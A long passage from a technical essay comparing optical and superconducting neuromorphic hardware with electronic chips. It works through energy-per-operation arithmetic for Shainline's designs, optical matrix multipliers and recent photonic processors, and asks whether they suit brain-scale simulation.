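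Synapses take up space as well as waveguides. Primavera and Shainline estimate that a superconducting synapse measures about 30 micrometres across, and that fitting a million neurons on a wafer would require about eight layers of synaptic circuits. At the time of their estimate, engineers had stacked two layers of Josephson junctions.

### The firing rate behind one watt

Shainline's figure of one watt per wafer is only meaningful with a firing rate, which he doesn't state beside it. It can be worked out from the light pulse. A pulse of 10,000 photons carries about 1 fJ, and at his assumed efficiency of 10^-4 it takes 10^-11 joules to produce. One watt shared among a million neurons gives each of them 10^-6 watts, so the average rate is

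10^-6 ÷ 10^-11 = 10^5 spikes per second, or 100 kHz.

Primavera and Shainline's own power formula gives the same answer for 10 billion neurons on 10 megawatts.

The neurons can fire much faster, at up to 20 MHz. If all of them fired that fast continuously, each wafer would need 200 watts, and the cooled machine would need 2 gigawatts. The claim of 30,000 times brain speed seems to be based on a comparison of top speeds, since 20 MHz divided by 30,000 is about 670 Hz, close to the fastest rhythms recorded in the brain. A brain that averages 0.1 to 1 Hz would average 3 to 30 kHz if it ran 30,000 times as fast, and one watt per wafer is more than enough for that.

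The figure of about one watt also appears in Shainline and colleagues' 2018 paper, but it doesn't follow from the paper's firing rates. The rates range from 100 Hz to 20 MHz, and the probability of each rate is inversely proportional to its square, so the average is 100 × ln(200,000), or about 1.2 kHz. At that average, the wafer would use about 4 milliwatts by the paper's energy formula. The error makes the design look worse than it is, but it also means the paper doesn't independently confirm the one-watt figure.

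In a chapter of *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025), Shainline, Primavera and Jeff Chiles give more optimistic numbers. The machine still has 10 billion neurons in a two-metre cube, but it uses 1 megawatt or less and runs over 100,000 times as fast as the brain. These figures don't require a new design. Raising the light source's efficiency from 10^-4 to 10^-3 cuts the power from 10 megawatts to 1, and 100 kHz is 100,000 times an average of 1 Hz. The wafers still have 1,000 synapses per neuron, so the objection about synapse count still applies.

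The chapter also calculates that the network could send an 8-bit number using 9×10^-14 joules, including cooling, which is less than 1/400 of the energy a GPU uses to read one from memory. If each bit takes at least one photon, this figure requires at least 0.6% of the energy put into the light source to reach the detectors. That efficiency is several times the one that gives the 1-megawatt figure, and over 10,000 times the efficiency the group had measured.

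### How large a machine can grow

Shainline's other argument for light concerns size. Groups of neurons often fire in rhythm, and he assumes that a system can act as a unit only if a signal can cross it within one cycle. At signal speed v and frequency f, the greatest distance is

d = v ÷ f.

Light travels 300 metres in one cycle at 1 MHz, which gives an area of about 10^5 square metres, the size of a large data centre. At 20 MHz the distance falls to 15 metres in empty space and about 10 metres in glass fibre. The two-metre machine is well within this limit, but a machine with a million wafers would be close to it.

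Shainline checks the idea against the brain. Signals in the cortex travel at about 2 metres a second, so they cover 33 centimetres in one cycle of a 6 Hz rhythm. He takes the flattened cortex to have an area of 0.095 square metres, equal to a square 31 centimetres across. Because the two lengths are close, he concludes that slow axons may limit the size of brains. But Lennie's figure for the cortical surface is twice as large, which makes the square 44 centimetres across and the match looser. Some axons carry signals at over 100 metres a second, although they are too thick for the brain to use everywhere.

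By the same reasoning, Shainline calculates that at any given frequency, an optical network could have 10 billion times as many synapses as a human cortex. That is an argument for building something much larger than a brain. At 6 Hz, light can travel 50,000 kilometres in one cycle, which is more than the Earth's circumference. Signals in an electronic machine housed in a single building have a sixth of a second to cross it, which is ample time even with queues.

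### An electronic wafer with 250 million neurons

A comparison in Shainline's 2020 article weakens the case for using light merely to match the brain. The article cites a 2017 design that stacks logic and memory across a whole wafer and could hold 250 million electronic neurons. Because the neurons share a communication network, they could fire only about 10 times a second with 1,000 synapses each. The last two rows of the table are derived from the published figures.

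| | Optical wafer (Shainline) | Electronic wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per wafer | 10^6 | 2.5×10^8 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Firing rate | 100 kHz average | 10 Hz |
| Wafers for 10^10 neurons | 10,000 | 40 |
| Synaptic events per second, all wafers | 10^18 | 10^14 |

Shainline presents 10 Hz as the limit that sharing wires imposes. That is severe for a fast machine, but still at least ten times the brain's average rate. Forty electronic wafers would handle 10^14 synaptic events per second, in the middle of the range for a human brain. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, the same traffic would allow an average of 1 Hz, which is still fast enough, though storing the extra weights would take more wafers. Like the optical machine, the electronic wafer was only a design, so its figures may also be optimistic.

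Fan-out is therefore a good reason to use light in a machine that runs thousands of times faster than a brain, or in one that is far larger and has to act as a unit, but it doesn't show that matching a brain requires light.

Energy use may be a better argument for light in a system that runs at the brain's own speed. With 10^-4 efficiency, a pulse uses 10^-14 joules per synapse, or 10^-11 joules with cooling. At 10^14 synaptic events per second, the optical network would need 1 kilowatt. Scaling the measured energy use of the four IPUs to the same rate gives 1.3 megawatts. Even with the efficiency of 5×10^-7 that Shainline's group has measured, the optical network would need about 200 kilowatts.

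These totals cover only the light, and they compare a design with working hardware. The currents that keep superconducting circuits ready also take power. For a chip with 8,100 neurons, Shainline and colleagues allowed 1 milliwatt for signalling and up to 9 milliwatts more for these currents. If the supplies used that much and kept running between spikes, 10 billion neurons would need about 11 megawatts, including cooling, however slowly they fired. Primavera and Shainline expect to reduce this by running one current through many devices in turn, but say the idea needs further analysis.

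### What engineers have built

Shainline's group at NIST first made a silicon LED, a waveguide and a superconducting detector separately, and by 2017 had put them on one chip and sent light between them. The link's efficiency was 5×10^-7, which is 2,000 times lower than the 10^-3 Shainline considers desirable for large systems. At the measured efficiency, his 10-megawatt machine would need 2 gigawatts to run at full speed.

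The group later used a superconducting amplifier to drive the LED, though the amplifier was on a separate chip and the light pulsed only 10,000 times a second. They also built waveguides connecting every neuron in one layer of ten to every neuron in a second layer of ten. The waveguides distributed light but did no computing.

The group then demonstrated synapses that respond to single photons. Lab Manager's report on the result described the next milestone as combining these synapses with light sources on the same chip to make a complete neuron. By 2025, according to Brunner and colleagues, the group had also demonstrated dendritic circuits and memory cells at the synapses. The full manufacturing process, which would put transistors, LEDs, waveguides, detectors and Josephson junctions on one wafer, was still unfinished.

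Shainline left NIST in 2024 to found a company, Great Sky, with Chiles, Primavera and Saeed Khan, another former NIST researcher. Great Sky announced itself in March 2026 with $14 million in funding and said it had combined the components into complete neural networks. In the long term, it plans to build a machine with more neurons and synapses than the human brain, running a million times as fast.

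The company says its approach can process over 60 million video frames a second, compared with 30 or fewer for a typical model on a GPU. The comparison is misleading because 30 frames a second is a normal speed for video, not the limit of a GPU. EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 FLOPs per image, so a V100 running at its full 10^14 FLOP/s could label 100,000 images a second. If the two systems did equally difficult work, the advantage would fall from a factor of 2 million to about 600.

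The first public test on an outside problem came in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026) reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory and its partners ran a Great Sky chip on recordings from a fusion experiment in San Diego. The chip sorted anomalies and forecast disruptions in the hot gas, keeping up with data that arrived a million times a second. In a third task, it predicted instabilities from simulated data. The company's announcement, published in Business News This Week as *Great Sky's High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas*, says the chip uses superconducting circuits with optical communication and is Great Sky's largest so far. The announcement doesn't give the number of neurons, the efficiency of the light source or the power used.

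The test is good evidence that the circuits can do useful work at high speed, but it provides little evidence about whether they can scale up to a brain. The partners plan to show a chip with a network ten times as large, in December according to the company and in early 2027 according to Brookhaven. The 2025 roadmap's first goal is a chip with 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, or only 30 synapses per neuron. That is not far above the 20 that Shainline and colleagues thought possible for purely electrical superconducting neurons.

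## How light can do the arithmetic of a neural network

In Shainline's design, light carries the spikes and superconducting circuits do the computing. Other engineers want light to do some of the computing too, especially multiplying a vector by a matrix, which makes up most of the computation in an artificial neural network.

A vector is a list of numbers, and a matrix is a grid of them. In a typical network layer, every unit computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. If the vector x holds the inputs and each row of the matrix W holds one unit's weights, unit i computes

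y_i = w_i1·x_1 + w_i2·x_2 + … + w_iN·x_N.

The unit then applies a simple non-linear function to its sum. A layer with N inputs and N units performs N² multiply-accumulates but applies the non-linear function only N times. Even a small network for reading handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, performs 89,400 multiply-accumulates but applies the function only about 200 times.

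Researchers tried optical neural networks in the 1980s and largely gave up. *The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023) explains why interest has returned. Most designers now build special-purpose analog machines instead of trying to replace transistors. In these machines, a physical quantity such as the brightness of a beam represents a number. Analog machines rarely achieve more than about 10 bits of precision, but trained neural networks usually work well with 8 or fewer.

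Light can pass through a device that multiplies and adds while losing very little energy, and this matters more than light's speed. McMahon rejects the popular idea that optical computers have an advantage because light is fast. Light in a silicon waveguide travels at about 40% of the speed of light in a vacuum, and electrical signals on a chip travel at about 20%, so the difference is small.

### A mesh of interferometers

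An interferometer with two inputs and two outputs can mix two beams in adjustable proportions. If the beams have amplitudes a and b, the outputs are

a·cos θ − b·sin θ and a·sin θ + b·cos θ,

where a small heater sets the angle θ by shifting the phase of the light in one path. The total power, a² + b², stays the same. *Addressing the programming challenges of practical interferometric mesh based optical processors* (2023) describes how a triangular mesh of interferometers extends this to N beams. With N(N − 1)/2 of them, it can perform any transformation that preserves total power.

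Most weight matrices don't preserve the light's total power. *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits* (Shen, Harris and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses a standard factorisation, M = U·Σ·V*. The light passes through a mesh that multiplies by V*, then through attenuators or amplifiers that scale each beam separately (Σ), and then through a second mesh that multiplies by U.

Shen and colleagues tested the idea on a chip with 56 interferometers, using recordings of 90 people speaking four vowels. Electronics applied the non-linear function between layers. After training on a conventional computer, the optical network identified 138 of 180 test recordings correctly (77%), compared with 165 (92%) in simulation. They attribute most of the errors to imprecise phase settings and detector noise.

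Losses make large meshes difficult, because light crossing an N × N mesh passes through about N interferometers in a row. If each one transmits 99% of the light, 37% survives a hundred of them, but only 0.004% survives a thousand. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) describes matrices larger than 100 × 100 as feasible if component losses are very low. The largest mesh it mentions is 64 × 64, from the company Lightmatter.

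Another problem is the power the heaters use. Those on Shen and colleagues' chip used about 10 milliwatts each, and a large mesh needs roughly two per weight. At 10 billion vectors per second, the heaters alone would use 2,000 femtojoules (fJ) per multiply-accumulate. NVIDIA's Rubin site uses about 290 fJ per multiply-accumulate in total, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Shen and colleagues suggest replacing the heaters with materials that hold their setting without power.

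### Wavelengths weighted by microrings

The broadcast-and-weight scheme represents each input by a different wavelength of light:

1. Each input sets the brightness of one wavelength.
2. A single waveguide carries all the wavelengths together and branches to reach every unit.
3. At each unit, the light passes a row of microrings, tiny loops of waveguide that each respond to one wavelength. Tuning a ring changes the fraction f of its wavelength that it diverts.
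4. The diverted light goes to one photodetector and the remaining light to another. Subtracting the second current from the first gives each input a weight of f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

The photodetectors add the signals because they respond to the total light they receive, whatever its wavelengths. Alexander Tait and colleagues demonstrated weighted addition of this kind in 2015.

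The number of distinct wavelengths limits how many inputs one waveguide can carry. Brunner and colleagues estimate about 430 channels for the main telecommunications band, at a spacing of 10 gigahertz. Every weight also needs its own ring. McMahon puts the highest density of photonic components on a flat chip at about a million per square centimetre, compared with 10 billion for transistors. At that density, the rings for a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix would cover about 100 square centimetres.

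### Multiplication at a photodetector

Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues argue in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks Based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2019) that meshes and microrings will be very hard to scale beyond several hundred channels. Their design encodes the weights in light, as well as the inputs, so it doesn't need a component for each weight.

A pulse with amplitude x meets a pulse with amplitude w at a beam splitter. One output carries the sum of the two amplitudes and the other carries the difference. Intensity is the square of amplitude, so subtracting one photodetector's reading from the other's gives the product:

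(x + w)² − (x − w)² = 4xw.

The inputs arrive as light pulses, one after another, and lenses send a copy of each to every pair of detectors. Each pair also receives the weights from its row of the matrix and accumulates electric charge, and the total charge after the last pulse is the weighted sum of the inputs.

Suppose the rows of the matrix are (3, 1) and (2, −1) and the inputs are 2 and 1. A pulse with the opposite phase represents a negative weight.

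| Detector pair | Input x | Weight w | (x + w)² | (x − w)² | Difference ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 25 | 1 | 6 |
| First | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | 0 | 4 | −1 |

The first pair of detectors accumulates 6 + 1 = 7, and the second accumulates 4 − 1 = 3. These are the two entries of the answer. A real device outputs these numbers multiplied by a constant, which calibration removes.

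An N × N multiplication takes N pairs of detectors and N time steps, so the hardware grows in proportion to N instead of N², but the machine has to generate N² weight pulses. Hamerly and colleagues tested the design's accuracy only in simulation.

### Why larger matrices take less energy per operation

Multiplying with light may take almost no energy, but the data usually starts and ends in electronic memory. For each input, the machine has to read a number from memory, convert it to a voltage and use that voltage to modulate the light. For each output, it has to amplify the detector's signal, convert it back to digital form and store it.

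Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, give energies for these steps, mostly based on existing components. An input takes about 12.4 picojoules, of which 10 go to the digital-to-analog converter. An output takes about 8. An N × N multiplication has N inputs and N outputs but N² multiply-accumulates, so the energy per multiply-accumulate is

N × (12.4 + 8) ÷ N² = 20.4 ÷ N picojoules.

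| N | Multiply-accumulates | Inputs and outputs to convert | Conversion energy per multiply-accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^4 | 200 | 204 fJ |
| 10,000 | 10^8 | 20,000 | 2 fJ |

At N = 100, the optical machine would use only slightly less than the Rubin site's 290 fJ, even before counting the power for its lasers and control circuits. At N = 10,000, it would use about 1/140 as much as the Rubin site. The two would break even at around N = 70. Anderson and colleagues also consider a future electronic chip that would need only 10 fJ, which would raise the break-even point to around N = 2,000.

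This calculation assumes that the weights are already in place. If the machine has to convert them too, it can spread the energy over several input vectors by sending the same weight pulses to several sets of detectors. For a batch of B vectors, Hamerly and colleagues' formula becomes

energy per multiply-accumulate = (1/N + 1/B) × E_in + (1/N) × E_out,

where E_in and E_out are the energies per input and per output. With N = 10,000 and the same component energies, a batch of 10,000 takes 3 fJ per multiply-accumulate, while a batch of 100 takes 126 fJ. A single vector takes 12,400 fJ, over 40 times as much as the Rubin site. A machine that uses each weight only once therefore gains nothing from the size of its matrices.

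The falling energy per operation isn't unique to light either. Analog electronic chips can store each weight in a memory cell and add up currents on a wire, so they also have only N inputs and N outputs to convert. McMahon stresses asking how much of any optical design's benefit comes from analog arithmetic and how much from light. Light specifically adds the large fan-out that Shainline also relies on and the ability to combine thousands of signals at one detector. These make very large matrices more practical, and conversion takes the least energy per operation when matrices are very large.

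### How much light a given precision needs

The detectors need enough light to give a precise answer. Photons arrive at random, so repeated measurements of an identical beam give slightly different counts. This variation is called shot noise. If a detector registers n photons on average, the typical variation is √n, and the relative error is

√n ÷ n = 1/√n.

Precision of b bits, meaning an error of one part in 2^b, therefore requires about 2^(2b) photons. Four bits require 256 photons and eight require about 65,000. Each extra bit quadruples the light needed and roughly doubles the energy used by the converter that reads the answer. By Anderson and colleagues' figures, this converter uses 3.2 picojoules at 7 bits and would use about 100 at 12 bits.

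The 65,000 photons are needed only for the final sum, though, not for each product. If one detector adds up 10,000 products, that is 6.5 photons per multiplication, or about 0.001 fJ of light, far below the 2 fJ needed for conversion. With larger sums or lower precision, the average can fall below one photon per multiplication. Most products then contribute no photon, but the total is still accurate.

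Hamerly and colleagues simulated this for networks that read handwritten digits. A network with 100 units in each inner layer needed 5 to 10 photons per multiplication to come close to its normal accuracy, while one with 1,000 in each needed 0.5 to 1. Both needed a total of roughly 500 to 1,000 photons per unit.

The energy of this light can be lower than the Landauer limit for a digital multiplier. Hamerly and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit digital multiplication must use at least 0.003 fJ, while the larger network needed 0.00005 to 0.0001 fJ of light per multiplication. This comparison favours the optical network because it is much less precise than 32 bits. But even an 8-bit digital multiplication would need about 0.0015 fJ if it erased 512 bits, which is Carlsmith's figure. The optical sums can fall below the limit because interference is reversible. The converters and memory around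 the optical part still use far more energy than either limit.

### Reading digits with less than one photon per multiplication

In *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested the shot-noise argument in an experiment. They displayed the inputs as the brightness of pixels on a phone screen. A lens projected each pixel onto a matching pixel of a spatial light modulator, a liquid-crystal panel in which each pixel's transmission represented a weight. Another lens focused all the light that got through onto one detector, which added up the products. The apparatus could multiply up to 711 × 711 = 505,521 pairs of numbers at once.

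With 0.001 photons per multiplication, a sum of half a million products had an error of about 6%, equivalent to 4 bits of precision. Only about 500 photons reached the detector, so shot noise alone would have caused an error of about 4%. With more light the error fell to 0.2%, or 9 bits of precision, and no further, probably because of imperfect focusing and interference between neighbouring pixels.

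The team then ran the digit-reading network with 784 inputs, computing one weighted sum at a time with light and applying the non-linear function on a computer. With 3.1 detected photons per multiplication, the network was about 99% accurate, the same as on a digital computer. With 0.66 photons, it was about 90% accurate. They used only 130 test images, so the 90% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The results were close to a simulation in which shot noise was the only source of error.

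At 99% accuracy, reading one digit took about 230 fJ of light, less energy than electronic processors typically use for a single floating-point multiplication. But this figure excludes the energy used by the phone, the modulator, the detector and the computer. The phone's screen and the modulator could change only tens of times a second, and the team dimmed the light with filters and short exposures instead of using a more efficient source. Wang and colleagues say they built the apparatus to study the limits of optical energy use, not to compete with existing processors.

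They suggest that light might account for 1% of a future system's energy, which would bring the total to about 0.01 nanojoules per digit, compared with about 10 for electronics. The energies in *Optical Transformers*, a later paper from the same group, make this look very optimistic. At those energies, sending 984 values into the network's three layers and reading out 210 would take about 14 nanojoules, because the layers are too small to spread the energy of conversion over enough calculations.

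Later work from the group needed less light. *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation*, published in 2025, reports 98% accuracy on handwritten digits with 0.038 photons per multiply-accumulate. A single photon could activate a unit in the hidden layer, though the final layer used more light. Training included the randomness of photon detection, so the network learned to work despite the noise. This confirms that shot noise is a weaker limit than the 2022 results suggested, but it does not reduce the energy needed for conversion.

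### Projections for very large language models

If optical machines work best with large matrices, they should suit language models well, since most of these are Transformers, whose layers consist largely of matrix multiplications. Anderson and colleagues combined a small experiment with simulations to estimate how much energy computing with light could save.

They computed about 10,000 weighted sums from a small Transformer, one at a time, on apparatus like Wang and colleagues'. They used plenty of light and averaged repeated measurements, so the experiment tested the accuracy of the equipment and not the effect of shot noise. They then added errors of the same kind to simulations of the whole model, and it still predicted text nearly as well as without them. The model also worked well with only 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs.

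Separate simulations added shot noise to models with up to 416 million parameters. When layer width doubled from 192 to 384, the light needed to match an 8-bit digital model fell from 340 to 170 photons per multiply-accumulate. The theory predicts this 1/N scaling with width N, and it held approximately at greater widths.

The energy projection extends these results to much larger models and compares them with NVIDIA's older A100 chip, at 300 fJ per multiply-accumulate.

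| Model | Width | Projected advantage over the A100 | Implied energy per multiply-accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG, 530 billion parameters | 20,480 | 140 times | 2.1 fJ |
| Hypothetical, 4 quadrillion parameters | 655,360 | 8,500 times | 0.035 fJ |

The simple formula of 20.4 ÷ N picojoules gives only 1 fJ for MT-NLG. The projection is higher mainly because of attention, the part of a Transformer that compares the words in a text with each other. Attention multiplies two sets of newly computed numbers together, so there are no fixed weights to keep in place and the machine has to convert both sets.

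The hardware in the projection doesn't exist yet. It would accept a new input vector every 0.1 nanoseconds and hold its weights in optical units of 10 million pixels each. The largest single layer of MT-NLG would need 168 of these units, and holding the whole model at once would take 53,000. A machine with fewer units could load the weights in batches, but it would have to resend the inputs repeatedly, which reduces the advantage. Anderson and colleagues say the individual components are already efficient enough, and the open problem is to build a system that is large, fast and efficient at the same time.

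The 8,500-fold advantage may also be too high because of an apparent arithmetic error. The paper assumes that a panel of 10 million pixels uses 2 watts. At 10 billion vectors per second, that is 0.02 fJ per multiply-accumulate, but the paper gives 0.002 fJ. If the projection used the lower number, correcting it would cut the advantage to about 5,700-fold. Elsewhere the paper gives a much higher power of 5.6 microwatts per weight, which would cut the advantage to about 500-fold. The same power would cut the advantage for MT-NLG only from 140-fold to about 110-fold, so the projection for existing models is more reliable.

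A further projection, of a more than 100,000-fold advantage, assumes 4-bit arithmetic, memory and converters that use less energy, and weights that take no power to hold. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that it compares this future machine with an unimproved A100. The 300 fJ baseline is still fairly accurate, though, since the Rubin site's figure is 290 fJ at 8-bit precision.

### Whether a brain-sized network would benefit

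A simulation of the brain's wiring meets few of the conditions behind these projections. It may tolerate low precision, since rat synapses seem to have only about 26 distinguishable strengths. But the projected machine uses each weight 10 billion times a second, while a human synapse receives a spike about once a second or less.

Each pixel draws power to hold its weight, even when the machine isn't using that weight. A panel of 10 million pixels draws 2 watts, so holding 10^14 synaptic weights, one per pixel, would take 10 million panels and 20 megawatts. That is about 15 times the power implied by the measured energy use of Graphcore's IPUs. Materials that keep their setting without power would eliminate this draw. Alternatively, the machine could use fewer panels and reload the weights at every time-step. With one-millisecond steps and 12.4 picojoules per weight, reloading would take 1.2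 megawatts, only slightly less than the IPUs.

Optical computing loses much of its remaining advantage when most neurons are silent. Suppose 10,000 neurons all connect to one another and fire once a second on average. In a one-millisecond step, about 10 of them fire, causing 100,000 synaptic events, but the optical machine has to read all 10,000 outputs at 8 picojoules each. That comes to 800 fJ per event, even if silent inputs and holding the weights use no energy. The Rubin site uses 143 fJ per operation, so electronics that processed only the arriving spikes would use less energy for the arithmetic alone.

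Real brains are also much less densely connected than this. With 86 billion neurons and at most 10^15 synapses, fewer than one in a million of the possible connections exists, so a program would have to find groups of neurons that connect mostly to one another. A dense artificial network that did the brain's tasks in its own way would suit optical arithmetic much better, especially if it served many users with the same weights.

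## What optical machines have achieved and what holds them back

If components use as much energy as Anderson and colleagues assume, an optical processor should use less energy than NVIDIA's Rubin chips once its matrices are more than about 70 numbers wide. The best-documented complete processor, from the Californian company Lightmatter, has matrices 128 numbers wide but uses about eight times as much energy per operation as Rubin. Its light uses very little power, as the theory predicts. Nearly all the rest of its power goes to the electronics that feed the light, control it and read the results.

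### Lightmatter's and Lightelligence's processors

In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two optical processors that companies had built with standard chip-making methods. Lightmatter's puts six chips in one package, including four optical cores that each multiply by a 128 × 128 matrix. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the package has about a million optical components and 50 billion transistors, or 50,000 transistors for every optical component. It performs 6.55×10^13 operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light:

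(78 + 1.6) ÷ (6.55×10^13) ≈ 1.2×10^-12 joules,

or 1,200 fJ per operation. The light accounts for only 24 fJ of this, although a laser always uses more electricity than it emits as light. The Rubin site uses 143 fJ per operation at peak speed, including its memory and network.

*Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lightmatter's processor reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic when it ran the image classifier ResNet-18 on a test of small photographs in ten categories. The network needed no retraining for the chip. The processor also ran the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari video games.

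Lightmatter describes its processor's accuracy and efficiency as comparable to those of electronic systems. That is fair for accuracy on these tasks, but not for efficiency. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.82 trillion operations per joule for this kind of processor and 5.65 trillion for NVIDIA's H200. The H200 figure assumes that the chip can skip half its multiplications because they involve zeros. Without that assumption, it is about 2.8 trillion at 8-bit precision, still more than three times Lightmatter's.

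The other *Nature* paper described PACE, from Lightelligence, where Liu and colleagues work. PACE multiplies a list of 64 zeros and ones by a 64 × 64 matrix. Electronic circuits then compare each total with a threshold to produce a new list of zeros and ones, and send that list through the matrix again (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). PACE therefore amounts to 64 of McCulloch and Pitts's textbook neurons, all connected to one another. Each pass takes 3 nanoseconds, about 1/300,000 of the one-millisecond time-step in a typical brain simulation.

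Lightelligence uses this loop to solve optimisation problems, such as dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The company adds a controlled amount of noise to help the search escape poor solutions. Dumé gives a speed advantage of 500 times over the best GPU-based systems, while Liu and colleagues say two orders of magnitude. Both figures are for a very small problem that has to finish quickly, which suits PACE much better than a GPU designed for large batches of work. PACE has only 4,096 weights, so storing one weight for each of 10^14 synapses would take 24 billion of its arrays.

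### Microsoft's analog loop

Microsoft's analog optical computer also sends its results round a loop, but keeps them in analog form. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, describes a machine built from 16 tiny LEDs, 16 light detectors and two panels of adjustable pixels, one for positive weights and one for negative. Each LED represents one number by its brightness. Its light spreads across a row of pixels, each of which passes on a fraction of the light proportional to its weight, and each detector adds up the light from one column. Analog circuits then apply the non-linear function and set the LEDs for the next pass.

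Each pass takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine converts the numbers to digital form only after they stop changing, which takes roughly nine passes. To reduce noise, the researchers recorded the result for 6.4 microseconds, about 36 times as long as the network needs to settle.

With 256 weights at 9-bit precision, the machine identified 95% of handwritten digits correctly. Kalinin and colleagues then ran 16 such networks in turn, with 4,096 weights in total, and reached 98%. But a digital computer first reduced each image from 784 pixels to 16 numbers, a step that used another 12,544 weights. The optical part therefore held only about 2% of the smaller network's weights. Conventional networks of the same two sizes scored 95% and 97%, so the loop added little on this test.

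Kalinin and colleagues project that a version of their machine with 100 million weights would perform 4×10^17 operations per second on 800 watts, or 2 fJ per operation. That would make it about 70 times as efficient as the Rubin site, but it would need a matrix 400,000 times as large as the one they built.

### Results from 2026

The fastest result comes from Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*. Ryan Hamerly is one of the team, and the chip puts his idea of multiplying at a photodetector into practice. It has 256 × 256 multiplying units, and both inputs and weights arrive as light. The team measured 7-bit accuracy across 8 × 8 channels at 120 billion pulses per second, and 6-bit accuracy across 256 × 100 channels at 20 to 128 billion. At the lower speed the larger test represents

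256 × 100 × 2 × (20×10^9) ≈ 10^15 operations per second,

which happens to be Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. The system also generated accurate text with a language model of half a billion parameters.

Zhou and colleagues put the efficiency at 330 trillion operations per joule, or 3 fJ per operation, using packaging that chip factories already offer. Their apparatus had 64 transmitters, but it would need 356 to carry independent data on 256 × 100 channels. The total speed therefore probably combines results from tests of different parts, and the energy figure is better read as an estimate for a finished machine.

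Meyer and colleagues built a much smaller but more complete machine, a processor in a standard rack that runs networks written in ordinary AI software. Its optical matrix is only 9 × 3, so it handles larger matrices in pieces and adds up the results digitally. It correctly classified 98.1% of handwritten digits and 72% of a sample of 400 photographs in ten categories. At its projected power of 2.5 watts, it would use 46,000 fJ per operation, over 300 times as much as the Rubin site.

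Many optical designs work best with fixed weights, so they don't suit the attention step in language models, which multiplies two sets of newly computed numbers. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (Ning, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that multiplies two such sets directly, whether the numbers are positive or negative. The prototype handles four pairs at a time and accepts new ones only every 80 microseconds, because it steers the light with heaters. Its typical error was about 2% when it applied filters to a photograph. The paper projects that a larger, faster version would use 105 fJ per operation with fixed weights and 217 fJ when both sets change.

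In November 2026, the German company Q.ANT showed a language model that runs partly on its NPU Gen 2+ optical processor and partly on an AMD GPU. The optical processor replaces one of the computationally demanding steps in attention with Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves of different frequencies. The Russian news report *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no comparison of speed or energy use. Q.ANT plans to sell systems in the second half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Фотонные сопроцессоры Q.ANT NPU Gen 2+ ускорят работу ИИ*.

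The most ambitious projection comes from Neurophos, a company in Texas. Its planned T100 chip would perform 4.7×10^17 operations per second at 4-bit precision on 1 to 2 kilowatts. Jacobs, in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*, reports that Neurophos doesn't expect to ship it before 2028 and is still building a chip to test the idea. The published figures also don't fit together. A 1,000 × 1,000 core running at 56 gigahertz performs

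10^6 × 2 × (56×10^9) = 1.1×10^17 operations per second,

so the advertised speed takes about four cores, while Jacobs says that only one fits on each first-generation die and that the T100 combines two dies.

| Machine | Optical matrix built | Precision | Energy per operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit block format | 1,200 fJ | Reported power |
| Meyer and colleagues | 9 × 3 | About 11% error | 46,000 fJ | Projected power |
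| Zhou and colleagues | 256 × 256 | 6 to 7 bits | 3 fJ | Estimate |
| Ning and colleagues | Four pairs per cell | About 2% error | 105 to 217 fJ | Projection for a larger chip |
| Microsoft (Kalinin and colleagues) | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | 2 fJ | Projection for 10^8 weights |
| Neurophos (Jacobs) | Test chip in progress | 4 bits | 2 to 4 fJ | Company projection |
| NVIDIA's Rubin site | None | 8 bits | 143 fJ | Specification at peak speed |

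Every optical figure below Rubin's is an estimate or a projection.

### Converting and controlling the signals

Lightmatter's processor uses 15 times as much energy per operation as projected. For a matrix of width N = 128, the projected energy for converting inputs and outputs is 20.4 ÷ N picojoules, or 160 fJ, per multiply-accumulate, which is 80 fJ per operation.

Part of the reason is that the formula leaves out the circuits that control the light. Optical components are sensitive to temperature, and Lightmatter had to stabilise each of its machine's roughly one million components individually. The machine is also slower than Anderson and colleagues assume. Its total speed implies that each core takes a new input 500 million times a second, a twentieth of the rate they assume. Any circuit that draws constant power therefore adds 20 times as much energy to each operation.

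Wider matrices should reduce the energy used per operation. Lightmatter's engineers say they could fit a 512 × 512 core on one chip, which would cut the conversion energy per operation to a quarter. The control circuits' energy per operation would fall by less if every weight still needs its own circuit.

Microsoft's loop spreads one conversion over nine passes. This works for networks that settle into a stable state, and the settling also helps correct errors from noise. A simulated brain doesn't settle, so the machine would have to read out which neurons had fired at every time-step, unless those neurons connected only to others in the same loop.

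### Limited precision

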